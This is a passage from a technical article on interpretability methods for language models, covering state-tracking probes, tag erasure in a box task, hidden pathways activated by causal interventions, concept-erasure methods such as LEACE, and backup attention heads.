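They conclude that the model attaches a removal tag to the object rather than to the object-box pair. The tag then suppresses the object whichever box the question is about. Word order may contribute. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "jar" cannot depend on the "2" that comes after it, so a tag there cannot encode which box the sentence names. Rewording the operation as "From Box 2, remove the jar" would show whether the tag becomes specific to a box once the number is available.

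### Three failures that the tag predicts

In the standard task, treating a removed object as gone everywhere always gives the right answer, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it gives the wrong one:

- The remove sentence names the wrong box. The hat is in Box 3, and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0". The hat should still be in Box 3.
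- Two boxes contain the same kind of object. There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- A removed object returns. The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0, so Box 0 should contain it.

They measured how often the model failed by treating the object as gone everywhere, then erased the tag at the object's name in the texts where it failed. The last column below is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that remained after the erasure.

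| Situation | Model | Object wrongly treated as gone | Failures repaired | Failure rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% | 29% |
| Wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% | 20% |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% | 15% |
| Same object in two boxes | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% | 7% |
| Object returns | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% | 47% |
| Object returns | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% | under 1% |

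The case with two pills is the clearest test because nothing in the text is odd, yet Llama-3.1-70B still leaves out the remaining pill in about a quarter of cases. When the sentence names the wrong box, by contrast, a reader might reasonably suppose that the writer made a slip and that the hat really is gone. CodeLlama often leaves objects out of its lists anyway, so its failure rate alone is weaker evidence. But erasing the tag restored the pill in nearly three quarters of the failures, which suggests that the tag caused most of them.

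The prediction about returning objects held for CodeLlama but not for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never failed. Llama's 50% repair rate is based on at most four texts. Even in CodeLlama, erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of these failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to get the order of the two operations right, which erasing a tag cannot ensure.

These rates come from the best single layer for each case, so they are somewhat optimistic. The method is also not a general remedy, because someone has to know which removals the model is applying too widely. Erasing the tag in the text with two pills would probably also return the pill to Box 0.

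The tag would also mislead a propositional probe that used it to cancel outdated facts. The probe would correctly leave the jar out of Box 2, but it would wrongly leave the remaining pill out of Box 3. It would then be reporting the model's mistaken representation of the boxes, which may be what a researcher wants.

### Available, used and updated

Yang's study of containers of coloured liquid, a single-author preprint on one model, Qwen3-4B, separates two further claims from the claim that a state is readable. Yang always read the vector at the last token of the prompt and distinguished three properties:

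- A state is available if a probe can read it better than a probe trained on random labels.
- The model uses the state if replacing it changes the output in the expected direction, by more than a matched control replacement does.
- The model has a reusable update if one fixed map for each action turns the vector before the action into the vector after it, works on containers left out of the fitting, and can be applied repeatedly.

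Availability comes first, but use and reusable update do not imply each other.

The probe scored 83% at layer 28, against 21% for random labels, which shows that the state was available there. To test whether the model uses it, Yang replaced the final vector to change the container's state and measured how far the model's preference moved from the old state to the new one. The effect in the table is this shift minus the shift from a replacement with a wrong state. It is measured in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and averaged over three datasets of 160 pairs each.

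To test for an update, Yang fitted a map of the form Wh + b for each action. The error is the distance between the map's output and the real vector after the action, divided by the distance the real vector moved. A perfect map scores 0, and leaving the vector unchanged scores 1.

| Layer | Effect of replacing the state | Error after one action | Error after two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
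| 16 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 28 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 36 | 4.41 | 0.55 | not tested |

An effect of 2.33 logits multiplies the odds of the new state against the old one by about ten. The effect at layer 36 is larger but less informative, because the output of this last layer almost directly determines the next word.

The replacement had no effect at layers 4 and 16, but this result applies only to the last token. At those layers, the model may not yet have copied the container's state from earlier words to the last token. If so, later layers would still copy the real state, whatever the replacement contained. Yang lists other tokens and attention among the places the experiments did not test.

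The maps fit best in the layers where replacement had no effect. A good fit was easier to get at layer 4 because the vectors there varied almost entirely along one direction. But the maps did not combine well in any layer tested. For a container that is filled with red and then with blue, Yang applied the red map followed by the blue one. At layer 28, the two maps in sequence had an error of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a single map fitted directly to the pair of actions. Applying only the second map gave 0.69, so including the first made the result worse. Fitting the maps on more data lowered the error for one action to 0.47 but hardly improved the result for two.

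To check that the test can be passed, Yang ran it on artificial vectors for the 120 arrangements of five items, built so that every action was a fixed linear map. The fitted maps recovered the vectors almost exactly. In a variant where the test items, which correspond to the containers, used a rotated coordinate system, the errors rose to 0.81 for one action and 1.05 for two, although the update rule was still exact and a probe could still read every state. Errors as large as those in Qwen3-4B can therefore arise even when the update is perfectly regular, if a single map doesn't fit it.

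Yang also trained small transformers on the same 120 arrangements. The six medium and large training runs all learned to track the arrangements, but their maps had errors of about 1.0 on arrangements left out of the fitting, roughly the same as always predicting the average vector. So a model can track a state without passing this test. The failure in Qwen3-4B counts against one simple form of reusable update at the last token, but the model may still have another.

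### Activations that the model never produces

An intervention can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In the two-dimensional example, natural vectors scored 10 or −5, and the projection created vectors that scored 0. If no real text produces such a vector, the later layers' response to it may reveal little about how they handle real texts.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions create unnatural vectors of this kind, including a replication of the tag swaps that Feng and Steinhardt used to study binding. Grant and colleagues stress that such vectors need not invalidate a result, because the change may lie in directions that later layers ignore. The danger is that the change activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

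To show how this happens, they construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of its three units is active. One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive. The natural vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which both give 0. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which give −1 and −2. None of these results is positive, so the unit stays inactive. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first vector for class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit computes 0.5. The network therefore answers A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that no natural example activates.

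In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. The intuitive safeguard of checking how far an altered vector lies from natural ones did not work. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to produce vectors closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did, by two common measures of distance. When Liu and Chen trained a search to find the direction that best changed the answer, 81 to 100% of its successes on this task depended on planted pathways, for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect.

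Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. In the unmodified models, a check for neurons active outside their usual range found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on them. However, the check missed almost all planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, catching at most 2.6% of them.

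The removal experiment seems less prone to this problem than a trained search. Tang and colleagues trained their probes to predict the state of the boxes, not to change the model's answer, so the training didn't favour a hidden pathway. They did choose the layer that gave the best results. Their interpretation also predicted mistakes on unaltered texts, which is stronger evidence against the problem.

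### Erasing too much or too little

A direction that predicts a removal may carry other information too. If the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example also helped the model identify the jar, the projection would have damaged that information by changing the coordinate from 2 to 0.8. This may have happened in Tang and colleagues' experiments with the put operation, where erasing the signal at the object's name often removed the box's original objects from the answer as well. In about 80% of these errors, the model named an object mentioned just before or after the correct one.

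The damage can be severe when a method erases many directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased grammatical information from BERT, an early transformer encoder, and measured how well it could still predict words. As a control, they projected out the same number of random directions. The results for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, were as follows, with an accuracy of 94.1% before any erasure:

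| Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasing grammatical relations | Accuracy after random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative null-space projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Iterative projection severely damaged the model, but random projections damaged it even more, so the damage is no evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations. With the two more precise methods, erasing the relations clearly did more harm than the random control. Mean projection erases the difference between the average vectors of the classes. In the two-dimensional example, this difference is (1, 3), and projecting it out sends both vectors to (1.5, −0.5), so no classifier can separate them.

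The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about where a model uses information. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT with its own method had the greatest effect at layer 11, whereas erasing it with iterative projection had the greatest effect at layer 6. Linear probes read parts of speech best before layer 11, so again the information was easiest to read in a different layer from the one where LEACE had the most effect.

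More precise methods still cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies in which linear erasure also removed information that the model needed for its task. In the box task, an object's name after "Remove" is always part of an operation rather than the opening description, so a direction for removal could partly encode which of the two the name appears in.

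A null result has the opposite weakness, because one projection may leave enough of the signal for the model to use. The failed erasure at the box number could have this problem, but the further attempts there, especially pushing the vector across the probe's boundary, make incomplete erasure less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Backup pathways

A component can also matter even if removing it changes little, because other components take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, using a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. Three attention heads help the model answer "Mary", which it scores 2.57 higher than "John". Removing all three changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of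 their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then after the main heads have been removed. Removing a backup has a much larger effect the second time. Ranking heads by this increase identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

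Apparent compensation can occur without a dormant backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads already work against the main heads in the intact model. Removing the main heads also weakens this opposition, so performance drops less than expected.

Backups complicate the contrast between the two tokens in the removal experiment. Suppose a tag at either the object's name or the box number is enough to suppress the jar. Erasing the one at the box number would then change nothing, as Tang and colleagues found. Erasing the one at the object's name should also change nothing, yet it brought the jar back. Either tag could still be enough, though, because the successful erasures were in early layers and the box number comes later in the sentence. If the model builds the tag at "2" from the one at "jar", erasing the tag at "jar" early enough would remove both.

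The behavioural failures show that the model applies removals too widely, but they don't rule out that it also uses a second, box-specific tag. The comparison of scores suggested some box-specific suppression, since a removed object fell further in the ranking when the question concerned its own box. A researcher could test for a second tag by erasing the signal at "jar" while restoring the original vectors at "2" in the later layers. If the jar stayed out of the answer, the model would be using the tag at the box number.
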